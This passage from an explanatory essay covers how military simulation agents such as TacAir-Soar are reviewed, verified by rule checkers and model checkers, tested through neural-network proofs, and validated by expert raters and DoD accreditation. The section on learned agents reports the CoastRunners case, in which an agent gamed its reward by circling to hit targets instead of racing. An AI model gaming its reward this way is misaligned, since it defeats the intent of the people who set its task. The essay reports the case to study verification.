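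According to Nielsen and colleagues, TacAir-Soar's developers hyperlinked its rules to the supporting documents, doctrine and interviews. An incident at a 1998 demonstration suggests why such links are useful. A human pilot in a simulator was leading a TacAir-Soar wingman by voice. The pilot used the radio vocabulary imprecisely, and the wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot then ordered it to turn to heading 270, the wingman acknowledged the order, asked for an authentication code and kept flying in the same direction. It was following procedures for that theatre, which required pilots to verify unknown instructions with a code, but its behaviour looked like a malfunction. A reviewer who can trace the rule to the procedure can find this out quickly, and can then ask whether a wingman should respond this way to its own leader.

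The experts who evaluated the agents also wanted to see more clearly what went into a particular decision, which a link to a manual can't show. SoarTech, which was bringing the agents into military use, built a separate display for this.

### What a reader could miss

Readable names in the rules often stood for details that the rules did not show. One RAND-ABEL statement orders a deployment to Southwest Asia if the deployment is authorised. Anyone can understand it, but to learn the size of the deployment, the reader has to find the function with the matching name, which in the simplified example sends 10 percent of America's tactical aircraft and one airborne division. In ModSAF and the Close Combat Tactical Trainer, a named task such as a road march could depend on a good deal of ordinary procedural code that no officer would read. TacAir-Soar also handled geometry in conventional code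 outside the rules.

Words of judgement raise the same difficulty. The escalation table depends on whether the risks are "low", and lower-level rules determine what counts as low. Two Ivans could share the same escalation table and still act differently because one rates the same situation as more dangerous. Davis and colleagues warn that the parts of such a model are only formally independent, and that the person writing the rules has to keep them consistent. Davis (1988), in *Explanation Mechanisms for Knowledge-Based Models in the RAND Strategy Assessment System*, says that the limiting factor in finding the relevant lower-level rules is often the user's intuition about where to look.

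RAND-ABEL ignored indentation, so a program's layout could also mislead readers. Shapiro and colleagues print a short program in which one statement runs only when a test inside a loop succeeds, although its indentation suggests that it runs on every pass. They included the example as a warning, since the non-programmers the language was for were the most likely to trust the layout.

The number of rules also makes them hard to check by reading. TacAir-Soar's 5,200 rules form about 13.5 million pairs. Most pairs could never affect each other, because they concern different goals, but nobody could establish this by reading them one pair at a time. Software can find some conflicts without running the agent, but checking every pair would still miss effects that need three or more rules. Wallace also doubts that there is a complete specification to check the rules against, and thinks developers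 of agents like TacAir-Soar can tell whether the design has succeeded only by comparing the agent's behaviour with an expert's. This is probably right for qualities that no single rule contains, such as how soon a pilot commits to a fight. It goes a little too far as a general claim, since a reader can spot a rule that allows firing on an unidentified aircraft.

Large rule bases were hard to maintain outside the military too. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to work out which parts a customer's computer order needed and how they fitted together. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Anyone who had reviewed the whole rule base would therefore have had some 3,000 changed rules to read a year later. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but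 it was getting harder to change, so Digital developed a more structured rule language to make it easier to maintain. TacAir-Soar was nearly as large, but it was probably easier to maintain because its subject changed more slowly than a computer maker's catalogue.

A thorough review was demanding. Davis describes how the Center for Naval Analyses reviewed a model of command and control by asking whether the developers had identified every decision, whether the model had a variable for every factor that could affect each decision, and whether every combination of values had a rule that reflected expert judgement. The last question can be checked by patient work or by computer, but the first two require knowledge of the subject, because a decision that the developers never thought of does not appear in the rules.

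People did not always read even the rules that were readable. Another of RAND's tables set out which Soviet commanders were permitted to use nuclear weapons at each level of conflict. In the printed example, once demonstrative use in Europe had begun, the global command and the commander facing NATO's central front had permission, but the commanders in the other theatres did not. This was one of a great many settings, and Davis and colleagues thought analysts would be paralysed if they had to work through them all. They therefore expected most analysts to copy the default values from a standard file after "only a casual review".

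Rules of this kind were inspectable in that someone with a specific question, some training and enough time could often find the answer. Davis considered even this much valuable. He argued that officials should consider how easily people can understand a model and its results when deciding whether to accredit it, because the officials have to answer for those results and explain them to others. He accepted that analysts could in principle do clear work with a black-box model by varying its inputs, but in his experience relying on this was usually "a recipe for disaster".

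### What takes the place of doctrine in a learned agent

Developers of a learned policy also start from somebody's idea of good behaviour, which they express in a reward function, demonstrations or a written specification. All of these can be easier to review than 5,200 rules. A reward function may be only a few lines long, and they can record the reason for each term, as the TacAir-Soar developers linked rules to manuals.

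But a short reward can still go wrong, as it did with the imaginary fighter that collected its bonus without ever firing. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a real example, an agent that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that an agent that maximised its score would also race well. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

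The researchers could trace the circling to the reward, and the reward to their own assumption about it. After training, the people who wrote a reward can still explain what each term was for, but they can't trace a single action back to a written reason. If a TacAir-Soar pilot made a strange turn, a developer could look up the operator that commanded it, the rules that had proposed that operator, and the interview or manual behind those rules. The boat's turn to the left came from all the weights together, and none of them has a source of this kind.

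Demonstrations have a clear advantage over interviews because they record what experts do. If a pilot describes a careful decision but acts from habit, the recording will show the habit. Developers can also note who flew each recording and under what instructions, and if a pilot turns out to have flown badly, they can remove those flights and retrain. But the recordings do not contain the pilots' reasons. Researchers can estimate which recordings contributed most to a particular action, but such an estimate is much weaker evidence than a link from a rule to a page of doctrine.

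The closest counterpart to a combat instruction set is a written behavioural specification for a language model. OpenAI has published one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. Both describe in ordinary English how a model should behave and, in many places, give the reasons. An officer could review such a document for a simulated commander without knowing how to program. The developers can then use it in training, for example by having a model grade answers against the text and adjusting the weights to favour the better ones.

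A reviewer can trace a sentence in the specification back to its reasons and forward to the training examples and tests that the developers wrote for it, but not to specific weights, because no particular group of them implements the sentence. When the Army changed a sentence in a combat instruction set, a programmer could edit the code for that task, whereas changing a sentence in a specification requires more training, which may also alter the model's behaviour on matters that the sentence doesn't mention. Editing TacAir-Soar's knowledge of radar could have side effects too, but its developers could at least compare the old and new rules and see exactly what they had changed.

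## Can an agent be checked without running it?

Comparing old rules with new ones shows what the developers changed, but not how the change interacts with the thousands of unchanged rules. Test flights can reveal some of these interactions, but only in scenarios that testers thought to try. From the early 1980s, developers of expert systems wrote programs that looked for faults in the rules, even before the system was complete enough to run. Later researchers tried to prove that an agent would never misbehave in a particular way, whatever the situation.

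### Conflicts and gaps

Suppose a simulated fighter has four rules for dealing with a radar contact. The rules depend on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the contact is hostile, whether it is in missile range, and whether the commander has authorised engagements in the area.

1. If the contact is hostile and in range, and engagement is authorised, fire.
2. If the contact is hostile and out of range, close in.
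3. If engagement is not authorised, continue the patrol.
4. If the contact is not hostile and is out of range, continue the patrol.

Each rule sounds reasonable. Three conditions with two values each give eight cases:

| Hostile | In range | Authorised | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 1 | fire |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | continue the patrol |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | close in |
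| yes | no | no | 2 and 3 | **conflict**: close in or continue the patrol |
| no | yes | yes | none | **gap**: no action |
| no | yes | no | 3 | continue the patrol |
| no | no | yes | 4 | continue the patrol |
| no | no | no | 3 and 4 | continue the patrol |

Rules 2 and 3 conflict when the fighter may not attack a distant enemy. Rule 2 sends the fighter towards the enemy, while rule 3 keeps it on patrol. Readers can't tell from the table which rule is right, because that depends on whether the rules of engagement let a pilot approach a target before receiving permission to fire. No rule covers a friendly or neutral aircraft at close range when engagement is authorised, probably because whoever wrote the rules was thinking about enemies.

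In the last row, two rules give the same result. This redundancy is harmless until somebody changes rule 3 to "return to base" without changing rule 4, and the two then conflict. A rule can also be superfluous because another rule subsumes it, meaning that the other rule already covers every case in which it applies. For example, rule 3 would subsume a new rule that said "if the contact is not hostile and engagement is not authorised, continue the patrol". Rules can also be circular, for example if one rule classes every hostile contact as a threat and another classes every threat as hostile. A program that tries to establish either fact from the other may get stuck in a loop.

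An early program that looked for such faults was part of ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment programmes. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe describe the checker in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982). It gathers all the rules that set the same quantity, such as the dose of one drug in a given combination, and lists every combination of the conditions those rules mention. In the printed example, seven rules depend on three conditions, so there are again eight cases. The checker reports two cases without a rule, one case where two rules give the same dose, and one conflict. In the conflict, one rule reduces the dose for some patients whose blood counts call for a reduction, and another does not.

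The team ran the checker repeatedly while building ONCOCIN. It found missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, which usually arose because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. It once proposed a rule for a combination of values that made no medical sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several of their yes-or-no conditions were really alternative values of a single condition. Suwa and colleagues give no totals, so it is unclear what share of the errors the checker caught. Both the specialists and the programmers found its tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules, as RAND's designers did with their own tables.

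### Why listing the cases fails

Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of cases to check. A simulated pilot with 200 conditions, which is not many for an agent that tracks several aircraft, would have 2<sup>200</sup> cases, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about 5 × 10<sup>43</sup> years to check them all.

ONCOCIN's checker avoided this by treating each quantity separately and ignoring conditions that its rules did not mention. Software can also compare two rules directly. Rule 2 requires a hostile contact out of range, and rule 3 requires that engagement is not authorised. These conditions do not exclude each other, so the rules can conflict whatever the values of the other 197 inputs. One comparison therefore covers every combination of those values.

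Chains of rules are harder to check, because the conclusion of one rule may be a condition of the next. KB-Reducer, developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, traced each conclusion back through the chain to the combinations of inputs that would produce it. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, a survey of North American work, that this took ten hours of processor time for a rule base of 570 rules. In the worst case, the number of combinations triples with each added input. Boeing analysed seven of its own systems with a later version and found a variety of faults. The worst case never occurred, but the tool still took a great deal of computing time.

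The checks that took the least work were often the most useful. COVER, a tool tried on systems from Bell Canada, NASA and others, found the highest percentage of faults with tests that looked at each rule for problems such as a condition that can never be true. Misspelling "hostile" in a condition would be enough to cause this problem.

No such tool can detect that the developers forgot a whole subject. COVER checked for missing rules only among combinations of inputs that existing rules already related to one another. If no rule connected fuel with interception, COVER might never report the lack of a rule telling the pilot to break off when fuel runs low. Preece considers this a basic limitation of all these checkers, since they examine only the rule base and contain no knowledge of the world.

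These checks also work best when a rule simply states that one thing follows from another. Many production rules are instead steps in a procedure, where one rule changes working memory and so determines which rules can act next. Soar's rules are even less like simple implications. In Soar, a preference could settle the "conflict" in the fighter example, and the gap would simply cause an impasse. A checker that ignored these mechanisms would report many false faults in TacAir-Soar.

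Military developers were slow to take up even the basic checks. *Validation of Human Behavior Representations* (Harmon, Hoffman and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that a simulated person's knowledge base is itself a program, so developers could borrow methods for verifying expert systems. It described its own field as having "few tools and techniques". *Verification and validation of fuzzy rules-based human behavior models* (Liu, Yang and Shi, 2008) later applied checks for incomplete, inconsistent, circular and redundant rules to models of human behaviour for military simulation.

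### Model checking

Model checking deals with sequences of events, which a comparison of rules can miss. Suppose one rule selects the operator "fire" when the commander has authorised engagement, and another launches the missile on the next step. If the commander withdraws permission between the two steps, the fighter shoots without permission, even though both rules are sensible and don't contradict each other.

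To find such a sequence, the developers first describe the agent as a state machine. A state is a complete set of values for the things that matter, such as the contact's identity and range, the commander's permission and the current operator. The rules determine which states can follow which. The developers also write a property in a formal notation, for example "the agent never launches a missile without current permission". The model checker begins with every allowed starting state, works out all the states that can follow, and continues until no new ones appear. If a state breaks the property, the developers get the sequence of steps that led there, called a counterexample. If none does, the property holds in every possible run of the model. A symbolic model checker uses formulas such as "not hostile and closer than 40 kilometres" to represent millions of states at once.

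The most detailed application to a Soar agent concerned a simulated copilot for an air taxi. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, wrote a program that translated the copilot's rules into the input language of nuXmv, a symbolic model checker. The copilot watched for an unreliable position sensor and helped the pilot find another place to land if the planned one was blocked. The team ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing, some taking as many as 140 steps of execution. They verified that the agent never changes sensors unless the current one is faulty and the pilot agrees. Among other things, they also checked whether the throttle setting stayed at or below its maximum of 1.0 and whether a large GPS error would eventually lead the agent to mark the sensor as unreliable.

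Together with simulation and a separate analysis of the design, this work exposed nine errors. The copilot had a rule for throttle settings below 0.9 and one for settings above it, but none for exactly 0.9, so the throttle could exceed its maximum. This is the same kind of gap as the one in the table above. In another case, the agent recommended a different sensor without checking that it was reliable. A reader can easily miss mistakes like these.

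Two of the nine errors were in the translation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that after the translator gave a variable the wrong type, every property that should have failed came out as proved. They noticed because they tried properties they knew to be false, and anyone relying on such a proof would be wise to do the same. The results also depend on the model of the aircraft's surroundings. When the team left out the relation between throttle and altitude, nuXmv produced counterexamples in which the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle.

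ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, is used mainly to test psychological theories. In *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models*, Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski (2019) translated ACT-R models by hand into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They proved that a published model of spatial reasoning with about 40 rules could never deadlock, that is, reach a point where no rule applied although the task was unfinished. The proof took 146 milliseconds. They also checked an artificial model with 1,000 rules in about 12 seconds, but each of those rules did little more than add one to a number. Their result suggests that a large number of rules need not be an obstacle to verification. It is much weaker evidence about a rule base like TacAir-Soar's, where rules for radar, tactics and formation flying affect one another.

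Progress since then has been modest. Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition*, translated three toy models, each written in both Soar and ACT-R, into a form that nuXmv accepts. The simplest decides whether to eat or drink. They did the translation by hand, found it tedious and error-prone, and did not run the automated verification. They also left out learning, including chunking. That omission would not matter for TacAir-Soar, whose developers had switched learning off, but an agent with 5,200 rules is still far larger than these models.

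### A proof against the wrong specification

Model checking tests whether an agent meets a specification. Wallace objects that this assumes the errors are in the implementation, not the specification. If an interview introduced a mistake into the specification, a proof that the agent meets it will only confirm that the agent repeats the mistake.

Even if a model checker had correctly proved that TacAir-Soar never attacks unless its working memory contains "hostile", the simulated pilots would still have attacked too soon, because they used a shortcut to identify enemies. Catching the mistake required knowing how long a real identification takes.

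The objection is strong against any claim that a proof can replace expert judgement, but weaker against proofs of particular prohibitions. Preece recounts that the computer scientist John Rushby suggested separating the best behaviour, which may be too hard to define, from minimum requirements, including things the system must never do. Nobody can write down everything that makes a good fighter pilot, but "never launch a missile without permission" is short enough for a commander to read and approve. Wallace also presents comparing agents with experts as a complement to model checking. For an agent with a rule base, it makes sense to prove the prohibitions and have experts judge style and tactics.

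### Proving a bound on a network

A learned policy has no rules to compare, but it is still a mathematical function, so developers can sometimes prove things about it. They choose a region of inputs and try to prove that the outputs stay within a set limit throughout it. For the small fighter network described earlier, they might try to prove that the network never pushes the stick forward when the aircraft is below 300 metres with its nose down. Testing cannot cover this whole region because it contains infinitely many combinations of speed, height, attitude and other inputs.

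A much smaller network shows how such a proof works. It has one input, *x*, between 0 and 2, and two intermediate units. Each unit computes a sum and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is negative. The first unit's sum is *x*, and the second's is *x* − 1. The output is the first unit's value minus the second's:

output = max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

The aim is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The verifier first computes a range for each unit separately. The first unit's value lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the highest value of the first unit with the lowest value of the second, and no single *x* produces both.

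The verifier therefore splits the region at *x* = 1, where the second unit switches on. Below 1, the second unit gives zero, so the output is *x* and can't exceed 1. Above 1, both units are on, and the output is *x* − (*x* − 1), which equals 1. The output never exceeds 1 in either half, so the property holds throughout the region.

Each unit that might be on or off can double the number of pieces. The small fighter network has 128 such units, so it can have up to 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) on/off patterns. Verifiers can often avoid checking every pattern by showing that a unit is always on or always off in a given region, and a good bound may prove the property without any splitting. The difficulty depends heavily on the region. A proof for a narrow range of speeds and heights may take seconds, while one for every speed and height at which the aircraft can fly may never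 finish.

The best-known early result concerned ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had compressed a very large table of advice into 45 neural networks, each with 300 intermediate units. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a verifier called Reluplex to prove several properties of these networks. One was that certain networks never give the all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The verifier also found a counterexample to another property. When the aircraft were far apart vertically and the previous advice was a gentle left turn, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or give the all-clear, but in at least one situation it did neither. Some of the proofs took more than a day.

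ACAS Xu is now a standard test problem. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which each set of problems, including the one for ACAS Xu, had to fit within six hours. Tools scored ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and none if they ran out of time, and they lost 150 points for a wrong answer. One test network, the image classifier VGG-16, has about 138 million weights, far more than any policy for flying a simulated fighter is likely to need, but a check on an image network typically covers only a single picture and very slight changes to it. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. One competing team also offers a method that handles larger networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

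None of this comes close to verifying a language model with billions of weights that plays a commander. Even with a far faster verifier, someone would have to define the region of inputs to check. "All situations in which the enemy has offered a ceasefire" is easy to understand, but nobody can list the texts that describe such a situation or give a formula for them.

The same difficulty affects smaller networks in a milder form. A property of a Soar agent can refer to anything in working memory, such as "threat" or the current operator, but a property of a network can normally refer only to its inputs and outputs, because the units in between have no agreed meaning. That is enough when the inputs and outputs are numbers with physical units, such as height and stick position. But if the input is a camera image, the property can't use "the aircraft is hostile" as a condition.

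Most of these proofs also concern a single decision. To show that a fighter will never hit the ground, the verifier has to combine the network with a model of the aircraft, work out every position the aircraft could reach a tenth of a second later, and repeat this for the whole flight. The uncertainty tends to grow at each step. Some of the tools in the competition can do this over a limited time for a network that controls a vehicle, such as a car keeping a safe distance.

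### Copying a network into a tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something easier to check. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published VIPER, a method that extracts a decision tree from a learned policy. The network first controls the agent while a program records each situation and the network's action. A learning algorithm then builds a tree that predicts these actions. Next, the tree controls the agent, and its mistakes lead to situations the network never reached. The program looks up what the network would have done there, adds the answers to the recordings and builds a new tree. This avoids the problem that the Hughes team saw in recordings, since the program can query the network about any situation. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have serious consequences.

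Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for a toy version of the video game Pong and proved that the tree never loses. Abhinav Verma and colleagues looked for short readable programs instead of trees. In a car-racing simulator, these programs could drive more smoothly than learned networks and adapted more easily to tracks they had not trained on.

The tree is still a copy, so a proof about it may not hold for the network. Suppose a tree agrees with a fighter network in 99 percent of situations. At ten decisions a second, a five-minute duel involves 3,000 decisions, so the two will disagree about 30 times on average. The disagreements may also be concentrated in unusual situations, which are often the ones that worry a reviewer most. The developers can avoid the problem by using the tree as the agent and discarding the network, but then they have to accept any loss of skill from the copying.

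Trees also represent smooth relationships between inputs poorly, because each branch usually tests one input against a threshold, such as "distance less than 900 metres". If the network turns at a distance that varies smoothly with speed, the tree has to approximate this with many separate thresholds, and a close approximation may need thousands of branches. A reviewer can read every branch, but faces the same difficulty as with TacAir-Soar's 5,200 rules, without the interviews and manuals that explained what those rules were for.

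### What cheap proofs would change

Until recently, proofs about ordinary software took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs concern failures such as crashes and memory errors in 239 test programs built on the libraries, and they apply to inputs of less than 64 megabytes on a modelled computer.

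In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports on proofs too long for any person to read, but a proof checker can confirm every step. People still have to read the statement being proved and the assumptions about the computer. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but Wallace made essentially the same point in 2009.

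A language model that writes proofs could remove much of the labour of checking hand-written agents. It could translate the rules for a model checker, a step Ganeriwala and colleagues found very tedious, and prove that the translation is faithful. It could also verify the conventional code that handled TacAir-Soar's geometry, and repeat all of this whenever someone edited a rule. Nobody has yet shown this for an agent of TacAir-Soar's size, but a rule base is ordinary software, which has become easier to verify. The "no crash" property in Anthropic's work was convenient because it means the same thing for every library, but someone who knows the subject must write properties such as "never attack an unidentified aircraft" for each agent.

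Learned policies stand to gain less from proofs. It should now be quite feasible to prove that the program that runs a network never crashes, but that program would run a badly trained network just as reliably as a good one. Proving things about the weights is harder. When a person writes a program that works, there is usually a reason it works, and the proof can follow that reason. Training can produce weights that work without any such reason, so the shortest proof may be an enormous list of cases. A better prover might still find patterns that today's verifiers miss. For now, it is probably more practical to prove things about a small hand-written monitor that limits what the network can do.

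Proofs that are easy to produce may help most with agents that a language model has written as a readable script. The model could produce a behaviour tree together with a proof that no branch makes the agent fire on an aircraft marked as unidentified. The reviewer would then need to approve that one-sentence claim and find out how the simulation decides that an aircraft is identified.

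## How do experts judge whether an agent behaves correctly?

Developers usually relied on face validation, in which people who have done the job watch the agent and say whether its behaviour looks right. These experts judge, for example, whether a simulated pilot turns too early or abandons a fight that a real pilot would continue. A reviewer can approve a rule such as "never fire on an aircraft marked as unidentified" without seeing the agent fly, but these other questions are matters of judgement. Goerger's *Validating Human Behavioral Models for Combat Simulations* described face validation in 2003 as the most common way to validate models of human behaviour.

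### How face validation works

Suppose an air force wants a simulated wingman for training. The people in charge of validation first choose scenarios from the missions the wingman will fly, such as a routine patrol, a surprise attack and a flight in which the leader's radio fails. Experienced pilots then watch the wingman on a screen or fly with it in a simulator. They also give it orders, change the situation and see how it responds.

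The pilots record their judgements, preferably on a form that asks about specific things ("stayed in formation during the turn") and leaves room for comments. The developers decide which complaints point to faults in the agent and correct those faults. They then rerun the same scenarios to see whether the corrections worked, and add new ones, because they may have fitted the agent too closely to the old ones.

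The cycle is supposed to end when the experts are satisfied, but Goerger reports that validation routinely came at the end of development and had to fit into the remaining time and money. One way to save both was to use fewer experts and fewer runs. The Pentagon's guidance, like the Navy's procedure, called for checks throughout development. A developer who leaves them to the end may discover a mistaken tactic only after dozens of rules depend on it.

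At a workshop in 2002, validation specialists discussed problems with the experts themselves. An expert can lose sight of what the model is for. For example, an infantry officer might complain that simulated soldiers never get tired, although the study is about radio ranges. Other experts are too busy to evaluate the model properly, or don't understand the simulation. Loyalty may also lead experts to judge a model less harshly if their own service paid for it. Face validation usually considered only what an agent visibly did, although pilots could use a program called Debrief to ask why some agents had acted as they did.

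### Why measurements could not settle it

A simulated pilot can't be checked the way a simulated missile can. Developers can fire a real missile on a test range, track it, and see whether the simulated flight path matches the real one to within a number of metres they set in advance. But two good pilots may respond differently to the same attack, and one pilot may respond differently from one day to the next, so a difference between the agent and a recorded human isn't necessarily an error.

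Guidance from the Defense Modeling and Simulation Office, which Goerger summarises, gave four reasons why behaviour is hard to validate. Even a simple behaviour allows a very large number of actions. A small change in the situation can produce a large change in the response, so testers can't safely assume that an agent behaves sensibly in situations that fall between two they have tried. Some models include random choices, which make a run hard to repeat. Others are so sensitive to their starting conditions that a slight change produces a different battle.

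There was also little to compare the agents with. Armed forces record some exercises in detail, but an agent will meet many situations in which nobody has recorded what a person did. And there is no complete specification to use instead, as Wallace argued about TacAir-Soar. An experienced officer can at least give an opinion about a situation that nobody has recorded.

### What the 1998 panel recommended

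The National Research Council's Panel on Modeling Human Behavior and Command Decision Making thought the armed forces relied on such opinions too readily. It saw "very little quality control" in the models of human behaviour then in use, and recommended a formal accreditation procedure specifically for these models.

Developers would first have to show that the model ran and met its design. If it made random choices, they would need to run it repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. The panel considered full validation impossible for anything so complex, so developers would then have to show that the model matched real behaviour under at least some conditions, which they would choose to fit its intended use. They would also have to describe the range of behaviour it could produce and supply documentation that would let someone else run and modify it. The panel wanted the validation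 team to include specialists who had not helped to build the model.

The National Research Council panel preferred to use recordings from live training as evidence, such as the Army's exercises at the National Training Center and the Air Force's Red Flag, or data from laboratory experiments. It treated expert judgement as "the alternative of last resort", for subjects where too little was known and new data would cost too much. How closely a model has to match the data depends on the question. If planners want to know how many aircraft they will lose, the model's average losses should equal the real ones. If they only want to know which of two formations loses fewer, the panel considered it enough for the model's results to rise and fall with the real ones.

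Most models fell far short of both standards. The panel found that few models of individual combatants or units had been statistically compared with real data. For many, the only validation was an argument that their simplifications were reasonable. The panel's advice was sound but expensive to follow, and five years later Goerger still found that most validation depended on experts, so it mattered how good they were at it.

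### 182 officers and one simulated squad

Goerger, McGinnis and Darken (2004), in *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, tested how experts judge agent behaviour with 182 Army officers at Fort Benning, Georgia. The officers were lieutenants and captains on an infantry course, with experience of urban warfare. In groups of 20 to 30, they watched simulated soldiers move through a model of the base's 28-building training village. The simulated soldiers carried out two attacks and one defence, performing some tasks correctly and others badly. The officers answered 159 questions on worksheets adapted from those the Army uses to assess real infantry.

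The researchers told some officers that they were watching a recording of real soldiers and others that they were watching a simulation. They also varied the form. Some officers could only pass or fail each item, while others used a five-point or seven-point scale. The researchers then looked for four patterns that they classed as bias:

| Pattern | What counted | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance bias | gave no clear verdict on at least 20% of the questions | 23 (13%) |
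| Anchoring bias | kept to the first verdict on more than 90% of later questions, despite contrary evidence | 30 (16%) |
| Confirmation bias | gave an overall grade out of line with their grades for the parts | 55 (30%) |
| Contrast bias | became markedly harsher or more lenient partway through | 5 (3%) |

In all, 97 officers, or 53 percent, showed at least one of these patterns. The officers' answers to about a third of the questions also varied too widely to show a common view, although everyone in a room had watched the same screen.

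Not all of this was necessarily bad judgement. One officer answered only 16 of the 159 questions because, in the officer's view, the display did not show enough to judge the rest, and this may have been the most careful response. An officer can also reasonably give an overall grade that differs from the average of its parts, for example by failing a squad that does twenty things correctly and then walks into a street covered by a machine gun. Goerger and colleagues partly allow for this when they suggest letting experts give more weight to the items they think matter most. The 53 percent is therefore better read as the share of officers whose answers needed further checking.

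The form made a large difference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two pass-fail groups gave the soldiers' individual skills average scores of 0.82 and 0.92. The four groups using graded scales gave averages from 0.48, which was a fail, to 0.67. Part of this gap is arithmetic. If everyone in a group thinks the soldiers are slightly better than adequate, the group will average about 0.6 on a graded scale but 1.0 on a pass-fail form. Even so, an official who saw only the final number could have come away with quite different impressions of the same squad. No form was best at everything: the pass-fail form gave more consistent and accurate results for whole tasks and scenarios, and the seven-point scale did better on the small steps within a task. (Accuracy here means agreement with an answer key.)

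The choice of experts also affected the scores. Leaving out the 97 officers raised the average score for individual skills from 0.68 to 0.80 and changed six of the groups' average scores from a fail to a pass.

Among officers using the seven-point scale, Goerger and colleagues found no difference in the number who were biased between those who thought they were watching people and those who thought they were watching a program. They concluded that the Army's worksheets are as valid for simulated soldiers as for real ones. This goes further than the evidence, since failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. *Validating Human Behavior Representations* (Campbell and Bolton, 2005) makes this point about validation in general, explaining that the usual significance tests are designed to detect differences, so they can't establish that a model behaves like a person.

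### Making the ratings more reliable

Several of the remedies came from the assessment of human employees. Goerger and colleagues recommend training raters with examples of poor, fair and excellent performance, and using practice sessions to identify those who ignore the procedure. They also recommend describing each point on the scale, so that different officers mean the same thing by a "3". Software could compare each overall grade with the grades for its parts as the expert fills in the form, and prompt the expert to explain any inconsistency. This seems the best suggestion, because it distinguishes carelessness from cases like that of the machine gun.

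Goerger had earlier proposed certifying experts, somewhat as courts restrict who may testify on technical matters. Candidates would need formal education and practical experience in their subject, and some familiarity with simulations. Certification would keep out unqualified people, but every officer at Fort Benning had relevant experience and they still disagreed.

Campbell and Bolton put more weight on independence. The experts who helped to build the model should not be the only ones to judge it, because they have a stake in the result. Several experts should each reach a verdict before they compare notes. People in the field called the practice to avoid BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Campbell and Bolton think even careful ratings are not enough by themselves, and they suggest testing more directly whether the model does its job. An opponent in a training simulator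 is meant to make trainees better, so its developers could check whether trainees who face it improve more than those who don't. In one experiment, Bolton and colleagues generated feedback for trainees from three models of the same expert, each assuming a different way of reasoning. At most one model could have been right about how the expert thought, but feedback from all three improved the trainees' performance.

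### Who approves an agent, and for what

Expert ratings are evidence for accreditation, but the experts don't make the decision. Under the Pentagon's 1994 directive, each military service or defence agency accredited the models that supported its own major decisions. The official responsible for accreditation appointed someone to carry out the validation, normally the model's sponsor, according to Goerger. This was convenient because the sponsor knew the model and had the budget, but it was also why the 1998 panel wanted outsiders on the team.

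The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2009) kept the rule that approval covers only a stated use. Suppose the officers at Fort Benning had approved the simulated squad for teaching lieutenants how to clear a village, and the Army then wanted to use it to choose between two rifles. The lieutenants needed simulated soldiers who moved plausibly between buildings, and nobody had asked whether those soldiers aimed, missed and reloaded as real ones do. Even high ratings from the first review would not cover shooting, so the Army would need new scenarios, new questions and perhaps different experts.

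In September 2024, the Department of Defense replaced the 2009 instruction with *DoDI 5000.61* (2024), which sets the procedures for verifying, validating and accrediting models, simulations and their associated data. Two manuals followed that December. *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers simulations that support operational and live-fire tests, which show whether equipment works in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the same kinds of test for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests at earlier stages.

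Which of these documents applies to a learned fighter pilot depends on how the pilot is used. If a neural network flies an opponent in a training simulator, the general instruction is the natural place to look. If the same network flies a real drone, the drone is an AI-enabled system. If it flies simulated enemies in a study that supports the drone's operational test, the manual on simulations for testing applies. In that case, older guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, also requires the agency running the test to do its own accreditation of the simulation, using criteria it has set for that purpose. DOT&E has to agree to the plan first.

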